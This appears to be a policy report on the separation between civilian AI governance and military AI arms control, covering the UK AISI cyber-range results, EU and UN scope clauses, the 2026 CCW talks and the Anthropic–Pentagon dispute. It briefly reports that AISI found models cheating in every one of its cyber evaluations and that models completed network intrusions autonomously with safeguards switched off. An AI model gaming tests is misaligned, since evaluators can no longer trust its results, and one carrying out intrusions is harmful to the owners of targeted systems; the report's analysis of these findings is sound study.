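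The comparison was between models, with no human group. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
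| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

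The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an attacker using the public versions would have to get round. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Zorz adds that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and that a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. All 23 successes were on this network, so they are limited evidence of how the models would perform on others.

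In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a high score on any such test may partly reflect a shortcut that a real target would not have.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That is the usual question in biology, but it matters less here because if a model can complete an intrusion by itself, a person with no skill could in principle order one for the price of a hotel room. That person would still need access to a capable model without working safeguards. Criminals might get it by defeating a public model's safeguards, stealing a model, or waiting for an open-weight model to catch up. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one able to do what GPT-6 Astra did would arrive in the first half of 2027, but nobody knows whether that gap will hold.

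### How firm the evidence is for each route

Misuse is the best documented of the three routes, but the strength of the evidence varies by domain. It is strongest for cyberattacks, where the results of controlled tests are consistent with a real criminal campaign. AI has certainly been misused in politics, but its effect on votes is uncertain. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence comes from demonstrations and trials, and it gives more reason for concern about trained people who get stuck than about complete beginners.

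Within a year, accidents have gone from speculation to documented cases. The known cases did little damage, and none has caused a confrontation between hostile governments. But they show that a company can unintentionally break into a foreign government's computers and not notice for weeks. Neither export licences nor rules against misuse were written to deal with that possibility.

The causes of structural change are easier to document than its consequences. Governments are clearly competing over chips and models, and they distrust one another more as they do so. Whether this makes war more likely is a matter of judgement, as it usually is during an arms race.

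## Why the two fields developed separately

For most of the past decade, the people writing principles for civilian AI had little to do with the people negotiating over weapons. Part of the explanation is the scope clauses in legal texts, which state what a law, resolution or mandate covers and what it leaves out. Nearly every large agreement on civilian AI leaves out military AI, and the main talks on military AI leave out civilian AI. But the separation is older than most of these clauses, which date from 2024 or later, so something else must have started it.

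### Agreements on civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the exclusion with the most legal force. The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted from *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private arms manufacturer as well as an army.

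A company that sells the same image-recognition system to hospitals and to an air force is not selling it "exclusively" for military purposes, so it has to follow the Act, although the air force does not. Recital 24, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, deals with this case. According to its closing lines, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, a system sold for civilian or police purposes and then put to military use, "with or without modification", should not fall within the Act. Since Article 2(3) applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military, the sensible reading is that the exclusion covers only the military use and the Act still applies to the hospitals' copy.

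In 2021 the European Commission proposed excluding purely military systems, and the member states' governments then widened the exclusion to national security. ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, objected that an early compromise text left the limits of this exclusion unclear, including whether the Act would cover a company that built a military system on its own initiative to sell to armies, and whether peacekeeping counted as military. The final wording exempts such a company, because only the purpose matters. Peacekeeping remains open to argument, since the Act does not define a military purpose. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website for constitutional lawyers, adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

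The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes defence more bluntly than the AI Act does: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The article also lets governments exempt what they do to protect national security, provided they respect international law.

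United Nations texts on AI usually limit their scope to the "non-military domain". The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, has this limit, and so does a resolution on helping poorer countries with AI that China proposed a few months later. The Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that world leaders adopted that September, has it too. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which covers military AI in a separate chapter on peace and security.

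The compact also provided for a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats spent much of 2025 negotiating the terms, and successive drafts excluded military AI more strictly. The second United Nations (2025) draft described the compact as a set of commitments in the non-military domain but did not specify what the panel could study. In the third draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which would still have let panel members give some attention to military uses. The fourth draft, of 17 July, extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The UN General Assembly kept that limit in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), under which the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain".

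The panel has no regulatory power. Its main task is to write an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments had therefore ruled out even a scientific assessment of military AI in which the panel made no recommendations.

### Talks on military AI

The UN General Assembly made the same division between civilian and military AI in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). This resolution came from the First Committee, where member states discuss disarmament, and it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". It lists the stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", in the same words that the American resolution had used for civilian systems nine months before, so its drafters evidently consulted the earlier text.

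Discussion of military AI is further divided between forums. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", because those weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, already had their own forum. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed them since 2014. The mandate of the CCW's expert group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on these weapons (United Nations, 2025). Software that recommends targets to a human officer falls largely outside the CCW discussions.

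The third venue is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. They are less formal than the CCW, and companies and academics attend, but a 2025 report by Boulanin and colleagues describes both the CCW debates and the REAIM summits as "laser-focused" on military development of AI.

| Instrument or forum | What it covers | What it leaves out |
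|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems sold or used in the EU | Systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | "Matters relating to national defence" |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Digital cooperation in the "non-military domain" | Military technology |
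| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Research on AI and its governance | AI "for military purposes" |
| First Committee resolution (2024) | Military AI, chiefly other than autonomous weapons | AI "in the civilian domain" |
| CCW expert group | Lethal autonomous weapons | Other military AI; civilian AI |
| REAIM summits (since 2023) | Armed forces' development and use of AI | Civilian AI |

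### A case that falls between them

An invented example shows the gap. A start-up in Lyon trains a vision model that lets cheap drones recognise cattle and follow strays over rough ground. It publishes the model's parameters so that farmers abroad can use them. An armed group in a civil war downloads the model, retrains it on pictures of lorries and people, and installs it on drones that carry explosives.

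The AI Act covers the start-up's product. But tracking cows is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, and the Act's special duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models do not apply to a company this small, so the start-up has few duties. The Act excludes the armed group's use because it is military, and a European regulation would be difficult to enforce against a militia anyway.

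The UN's Global Dialogue and its panel on AI exclude military purposes. The Dialogue may therefore discuss the model when it is used to track cows, but not when it is used in an exploding military drone. The General Assembly included "open artificial intelligence models" among the Dialogue's topics, mainly with development in mind. The panel could probably study how criminals and terrorists use AI, because those uses are not strictly military. But governments can disagree about whether an armed group in a civil war is an army or a terrorist group, so it may be unclear whether the panel could study that group's use of AI.

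If the finished drone picks its own targets, CCW delegates in Geneva could discuss how much control a human should keep over it and whether it can distinguish combatants from civilians. They have no mandate to discuss whether the start-up should have tested how easily the model could be retrained before giving it away.

The First Committee's resolution is ambiguous about whether it covers the Lyon model. It covers the whole life of AI "applied in the military domain", including its design, but not civilian AI, and the Lyon model is civilian AI that is now also applied in the military domain. Diplomats could cite the same sentence either to bring up the start-up's choices or to stop the discussion.

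Humanitarian law still forbids the group to attack civilians, and if the start-up had made a chemistry model and the group had used it to make nerve gas, the Chemical Weapons Convention would forbid the gas. Those rules apply to the weapon and the people using it. The start-up makes its decision first, when changing course is easiest, and that decision is not clearly on the agenda of any forum in the table.

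According to Boulanin and colleagues, negotiators of the Global Digital Compact largely left out how people could turn civilian advances into weapons, because the compact did not cover military uses of AI.

### Why governments wanted the exclusions

European governments had a legal reason for excluding military AI from the EU AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the official justification, which rests partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the article that leaves national security to each member state alone. It also rests on defence policy being subject to public international law, "which is therefore the more appropriate legal framework".

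The Council of Europe was under a similar but older constraint. Its founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its scope, and its 2024 AI convention copies that exclusion almost word for word.

The argument from competence is sound, but it doesn't require an exclusion as wide as the one in the AI Act. The EU regulates exports of dual-use goods, treating the military uses of civilian products as a matter of trade. Lawmakers could have required makers of civilian AI to consider military misuse by outsiders without regulating European armies. The appeal to international law is weaker. International humanitarian law applies to military AI, but no treaty deals specifically with it, and the recital leaves the subject to a framework that diplomats in Geneva have been trying to add to since 2014.

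The General Assembly in New York faced no such constraint. It may discuss any matter within the UN Charter, including weapons, which it discusses every autumn. Its members chose to include the clauses that keep the panel away from military AI. The successive drafts show this choice but not who pressed for it, so the motives have to be inferred from how governments behaved elsewhere.

Military powers had an interest in keeping the two fields separate. An annual scientific report on how well armies' AI systems worked, or how often they hit the wrong people, would have been awkward for any state buying them. Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and neither would have welcomed questions about these weapons in a second forum.

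Governments without such weapons also had a reason to leave out military uses. The resolution on the panel and the Dialogue is mostly about development: closing the digital divide, building skills, and giving poorer countries access to computing. Delegates who cared about those goals could expect a dispute over weapons to take up the Dialogue's two days a year. Leaving out military uses may also have made agreement easier, and at least did not prevent it, since the UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

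That agreement did not last, even on civilian matters. The United States objected when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's 40 members, even though the panel could not examine weapons. The Inquirer quotes the US representative, Lovelace, as saying that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, and as complaining that the selection was not transparent.

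### The votes and talks of autumn 2026

The argument for keeping the two tracks separate is that each can progress without interference from the other. Both had an opportunity to make progress in November 2026 but made little use of it.

The CCW's expert group had done what its mandate asked. Its chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after three years' work (United Nations, 2026). The group had agreed on elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. By then, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, 66 of them members of the convention. A year earlier, 42 states had said the same in a joint statement (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

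The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. According to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), the United States wanted to keep working by consensus towards a non-binding outcome, the EU wanted "an ambitious negotiating mandate" and left the legal form open, and Russia thought restrictions premature.

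Procedural disputes took up much of the week. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Russia had blocked the opening session over the EU's right to speak and that the conference never formally adopted an agenda. He was giving his personal view, and the UN's draft report does not blame any government. EconoTimes cites other accounts in which Russia objected to observers in general, including civil-society groups.

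After talks through the night, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf points out that they avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions at Russia's insistence. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Brazil's ambassador remarked that diplomats are very slow, and that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that one might see the glass as half empty.

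The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority. Its autumn 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), up from 156 for the previous year's resolution. These votes somewhat overstate support for a treaty, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, and fewer than half as many states had said they were ready to negotiate. But even that smaller group would be enough to begin a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process of 2007 and 2008. Rauf expects their decision to depend on what the next two years produce. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.

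On the civilian track, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance a few days later by 79 votes to 57. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development, and support the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), following a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

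The sponsors were Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, which may have been enough to decide some delegations' votes. The stated objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, for the EU, argued that the draft was an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the panel and Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Kommersant that the supporters wanted a digital future free of dictation by certain countries and corporations.

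Governments agreed on little else about the draft, but none of the objections in these reports concerned its exclusion of military AI. The exclusion was intended in large part to keep great-power politics out, and it failed to do so. Within about a week, Russia had held up rules on military AI in one city and promoted a text on non-military AI in another. Both actions are consistent with wanting influence over civilian technology and no restrictions on its own weapons.

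Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned that month that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. If they do, commercial drones and freely available models like the one from Lyon will probably be a major reason. The two-year mandate from Geneva covers these weapons, while the New York draft is about AI for development.

The next scheduled chance to change the boundary between the two fields is the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, in the UN General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Member states may then reconsider the terms of the panel and the Dialogue, including their scope.

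### Causes older than the clauses

The timing suggests that the scope clauses did not originally cause the separation. The CCW talks began in 2014, and most of the best-known statements of AI principles appeared between 2016 and 2020, before the AI Act was even proposed. In November 2020, Boulanin and colleagues already found that responsible AI initiatives typically did not address military risks, "although they clearly should". No clause had prevented them from doing so, since companies and professional societies could include whatever they liked in voluntary principles.

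By 2022 there were more than 150 responsible AI initiatives, but most did not address peace and security. The scandals of those years help explain why. Journalists and researchers had found that software for predicting reoffending treated black defendants unfairly, that commercial face recognition worked worst on dark-skinned women, and that a political consultancy had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. These harms had identifiable victims, often in the same country as the company responsible. Possible future misuse of civilian AI, such as a militia using a cattle model, had no victims yet and received no press coverage.

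In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published principles that included a promise not to build weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025. The promise covered what Google would make and sell, but not what others might do with software that Google had made for other purposes and, in many cases, given away. Such a promise can even discourage further thought about weapons, since the company may feel it has dealt with the subject.

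Arms controllers had their own reasons for not engaging with responsible AI. They organise their work by type of weapon, down to separate protocols within the CCW. This works for weapons that delegates can define and soldiers can recognise. Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI cuts across these "technology-centric silos" because it is a component of many weapons but rarely a weapon in itself. The CCW took up AI by focusing on autonomous weapons, the one application that resembled a type of weapon. That choice was defensible because autonomous weapons were a pressing case, but it kept diplomats focused on finished weapons for more than a decade.

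States also run these talks, but most of the knowledge about AI is in companies and universities. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues doubted that governments could assemble enough technical expertise quickly enough to keep up. Outsiders can attend many meetings as observers, but only with the members' consent, as the opening of the 2026 conference showed. The First Committee has been more welcoming. Its 2024 resolution invited scientists and industry to send their views to the Secretary-General for publication alongside those of governments. AI companies still had little commercial reason to reply, because nothing under discussion there was likely to change what they could sell.

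National governments divide the work in the same way. In Britain, the AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department, the business department issues export licences, and the Foreign Office sends the delegates to disarmament talks. An official who wanted to raise the Lyon start-up's case would first have to work out which department was responsible for it. The UN Secretariat has a similar arrangement. According to the Inquirer, three bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates for the scientific panel: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. The disarmament office was not among them. Proposals to coordinate these bodies exist, but divided offices are as much a result of the separation as a cause, since governments set up joint committees when a subject seems urgent enough.

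The two fields are also largely separate in education. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2025 that universities had made only limited efforts to teach responsible AI. Free materials from civil-society groups were mostly in English and rarely connected AI research with international peace and security, except on the risk of weapons. An engineer could therefore take a good course on bias and privacy without learning about export licences. Poor teaching explains why individual engineers do not raise the subject, but it hardly explains why their employers, regulators and professional societies did not, since universities tend to teach what those bodies ask for.

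Some AI researchers had reasons to keep their distance from arms control. AI advanced quickly in part because people published their papers and code at once for anyone to build on, whereas arms control is associated with licences and secrecy. When OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model in February 2019, citing possible misuse, many researchers accused it of seeking publicity and betraying the custom of sharing. OpenAI released the whole model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, but a young researcher might have concluded from the episode that it was risky to talk about misuse.

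Fear for their field's reputation could push AI researchers toward arms control as well as away from it. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, partly because they expected such weapons to turn the public against AI. In 2018 more than fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. They called it off within days, when the university's president promised not to develop weapons without meaningful human control. AI researchers did approach arms controllers, sometimes forcefully, but they did so to keep other people from building weapons with AI. Far fewer asked the less comfortable question of whether their own civilian work could end up in a weapon.

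### The life sciences as a comparison

Biologists and chemists also publish openly and worry about their reputation, and several ministries share responsibility for their work. Even so, they have been in contact with arms controllers for decades. In 1959 the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed weapons, devoted a meeting to chemical and biological warfare. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons in 1969, three years before governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention. Chemical companies met governments in Canberra in 1989 to discuss the coming ban on chemical weapons, and the organisation that now enforces the ban has a scientific advisory board.

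Chemistry and biology differ from AI in two ways. Chemists and biologists had already made weapons for governments on a large scale, and this was common knowledge. After the First World War, nobody could maintain that chemistry was a purely civilian science. The treaties that followed also apply to civilian laboratories, because they define prohibited work by its purpose. Chemical companies had a strong reason to care about the wording of their treaty because they faced the prospect of inspections, while the biological industry, which faces none, has been less involved with its treaty.

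Biology became connected to arms control despite its openness, divided ministries and fear of a bad reputation. This suggests that the lack of any treaty covering civilian AI laboratories matters more than the attitudes of the people who work there. However, the comparison rests on very few cases, and AI has had less time to form such a connection. In biology, 47 years passed between the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned their possession.

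Biologists also had less contact with arms control than a list of meetings suggests. When Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two British researchers on biological weapons, held seminars with working life scientists in the mid-2000s, they found that few had thought much about the misuse of their research. Many knew little about the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for about thirty years. Biologists' codes of conduct were partly a response to this lack of awareness.

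## Arguments for and against connecting them

Ovink and Boulanin took the life sciences as their model when they argued for connecting responsible AI with arms control. Writing in August 2022 for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine, they credited decades of contact with arms control experts for biologists' awareness of misuse, and told AI researchers that it was well past time to catch up. That is a generous view of biologists, given what Dando and Rappert had found in their seminars, but the argument does not depend on it. Much of it comes from the 2020 report in which Boulanin and colleagues looked for a way round the deadlock in arms control. Set out as four premises and a conclusion, it runs:

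1. Civilian AI creates risks to international peace and security.
2. Governments cannot see or manage these risks alone.
3. The people who develop AI can act earlier than governments can.
4. Developers can extend the existing tools of responsible innovation, such as ethics boards and impact assessments, to cover these risks.
5. Therefore responsible AI and arms control should be connected.

The 2020 report is mainly about armed forces' use of AI, while the 2022 essay is about anyone's misuse of civilian products. According to the essay, taking precautions is also in researchers' own interest, because it will give governments less reason to impose restrictions that would slow research, such as limits on sharing data.

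### Responsible innovation as "upstream" arms control

According to the 2020 report, arms control is difficult to apply to AI for three reasons. Governments struggle to define the problem, because AI is intangible and only some of its many military uses are dangerous. Negotiations take years or decades, and the technology advances much faster. The major powers also distrust one another and do not want to give up an advantage.

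Boulanin and colleagues describe responsible innovation as an "upstream aspect of arms control", meaning that it acts before there is a weapon to negotiate about. Developers could change or stop work that might otherwise lead to a weapon. They could also warn governments early about problems that require a law or a treaty, and their standards and technical fixes could give diplomats a starting point.

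A firm that writes navigation software for delivery drones, for example, could design the software to refuse to fly over certain areas. When releasing it, the firm could withhold the code most useful for guiding a weapon. After sale, it could keep a remote switch to disable stolen drones. If customers kept trying to remove these limits, the firm could tell its government, which would then know of the problem before the drones appeared in a war.

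The report's own example is DJI, which built no-fly zones into its drones' control software. In 2017, while Islamic State was using hobby drones to bomb soldiers, DJI extended these zones over much of Iraq and Syria. Other companies soon sold modifications that removed them. DJI had introduced the restriction voluntarily, so it was free to withdraw it, and in January 2025 it replaced its compulsory zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot could dismiss.

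Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that responsible innovation "lacks harmonized implementation and enforcement mechanisms". Without common standards or enforcement, two firms can assess the same drone, reach opposite decisions and both call themselves responsible, and neither has to explain its decision.

### Whether military use is a harm

There is good evidence that civilian AI creates security risks, at least for cyberattacks and armed drones. A better objection to the first premise is that a country under attack may see its army's use of civilian technology as a benefit.

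Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germans have been arguing about whether universities should refuse to do military research. Around 70 German universities have civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. After the invasion, critics said that the clauses kept engineers from helping to defend a democracy, and in March 2024 the federal research ministry questioned whether they were still appropriate. That summer, Bavaria passed a law that forbids universities to adopt civil clauses and obliges them to cooperate with the armed forces when national security requires it. A teachers' union and peace groups challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court as an attack on academic freedom. Opponents of civil clauses had long made the same objection to the clauses.

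Supporters of civil clauses reasonably argue that a university should be free to refuse military work. But the clauses do little about misuse, because they govern only what a university sets out to do and for whom. A computer vision laboratory with a civil clause can still publish code that any army or militia can download. The Observer Research Foundation article similarly argues that treating civilian technology as a separate domain leaves its diversion and misuse under-discussed. A committee that asks what a project could lead to, whoever funds it, addresses misuse more directly. Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences have encouraged universities to set up such committees since 2014.

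The first premise holds if "risks" means the harms that nearly all governments condemn, such as terrorism, unlawful attacks and weapons of mass destruction. If "risks" also includes ordinary national defence, Ukraine, Bavaria and most defence ministries will reject the premise.

### What governments can do alone

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues doubted that governments had the expertise to keep up with AI, but Britain has since hired many experts. Few companies could have built the simulated networks that its AI Security Institute (AISI) uses.

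Even so, AISI concentrates on the most capable models and would have no reason to examine a small firm's model for tracking cattle. It also relies on developers for access to closed models. Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal because OpenAI reported it. Developers also understand how their systems fail. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that existing rules for autonomous weapons did not anticipate systems whose decisions are hard to interpret and whose performance drifts after deployment.

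Sceptics instead conclude from governments' limits that a general-purpose technology developed by civilians will be exceptionally hard to control, a view summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) from CNAS, an American security think tank. This is a fair warning against expecting a ban on all military AI, which CNAS also considers infeasible. But the same difficulty applies to developers, who have no more control than governments over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

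Governments therefore need developers' help, though less with the largest models than in 2020. They also keep powers that no company has. Project Ploughshares, a peace research group based in Canada, accordingly uses its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* to ask states both to impose export controls and to work with developers on impact assessments.

### What developers can foresee

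Acting early is useful only if developers know what to prevent. In *Emerging AI governance for international security*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) applies to AI a dilemma that the academic David Collingridge described about forty years earlier: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. A team training a general-purpose model can hardly list everything that millions of people might do with it.

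The drug-discovery experiment that produced 40,000 toxic molecules supports this objection but also suggests an answer to it. The company's researchers had worked on such software for years and, by their own account, had never thought about its misuse. Then Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited them to speak at a conference on that subject. They ran the experiment to prepare their talk, and later published a warning but withheld details that would have helped someone repeat the experiment.

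The developers did not foresee the danger on their own, but once weapons specialists asked about it, they found it with less than a day of computing. A single case cannot prove a rule, and chemistry has an unusually well-organised community of weapons specialists to ask such questions. On this evidence, though, the third premise depends on contact between the fields, because developers can act earlier than governments only if someone who knows about weapons tells them what to look for.

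The opportunity to apply safeguards to open-weight models ends at release. Ovink and Boulanin suggest safeguards such as anti-tamper software, remote switches and checks on who is using a product, but most of these assume that the maker still has some control over the product.

### Whether voluntary rules survive competition

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but still forbade using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms company, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million.

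Google made a similar change in February 2025, when it dropped its promise not to build weapons and another against surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Two of its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models also prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one anyway. Days later Meta opened the models to American defence agencies and their contractors.

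A single company's restraint may also achieve little. After Google left the Pentagon's drone-footage project, Palantir and others took over the work. This gives some support to a saying Günzel heard among his fellow engineering students, "if I don't do it, someone else will do it". Joint promises have limits too. In 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin call the letter very narrow in scope. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked much like one of Unitree's.

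These cases are strong evidence that companies abandon voluntary limits on military customers, but weaker evidence about safeguards against criminals and terrorists. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2025 that the makers of the most advanced models routinely take measures against political, criminal and violent misuse, although inconsistently and without always explaining their methods. Much of the difference is probably financial, because a company gives up a large and lawful customer when it turns away an army but loses almost no revenue by refusing to help someone make nerve gas.

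Those safeguards still cost money, and their value depends on the least careful supplier. If nine of ten companies check who their customers are, a determined criminal will go to the tenth. The 2025 report calls this a collective action problem and concludes that self-governance "will not be sufficient", so governments must set minimum standards. This is a considerable change from 2020, when SIPRI listed the absence of any threat of regulation as a political strength of responsible innovation.

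Some companies want such standards. Brockmann mentions that IBM gave up some facial recognition sales over human rights concerns and asked governments for tighter controls on such products. IBM also had a commercial interest in binding its competitors, which a common standard is meant to do. The fourth premise therefore needs an addition: developers can extend their tools to security risks, but governments must require the tools that cost money.

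### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A government can also push a company in the opposite direction. Anthropic already supplied the US military and had loosened its terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

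| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
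| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified network for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have so far ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*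 (Defense News, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The department may therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work. Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

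The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to upstream arms control. Anthropic made a typical responsible AI argument about safety, that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

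Yet Ovink and Boulanin recommend design limits and remote switches to developers. To an army that depends on the product, a remote switch that the maker controls is a weakness in its supply chain. Agreeing on the limits in advance and barring the maker from changing them later would partly address this objection. It would not have settled this dispute, because the department rejected the limits themselves.

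The ruling may affect other suppliers. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic argues, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, a company may hesitate to write such a restriction into a defence contract.

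### Who would set the terms

The dispute strengthens the fear that security agencies would come to dominate civilian ethics if the two fields worked together. In a milder example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Security displaced some of the older concerns of responsible AI in this case, even though disarmament diplomats were not involved.

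The distinction between arms controllers and the military can be unclear in practice. Many arms controllers have spent their careers trying to restrain armies, but the 2020 SIPRI report recommends that governments send experts with military as well as arms control expertise into responsible AI initiatives. They could tell an ethics board how armies really use software. The board can take their advice without giving them a vote or accepting their employer's money, and it would be wise to decide on both before inviting them.

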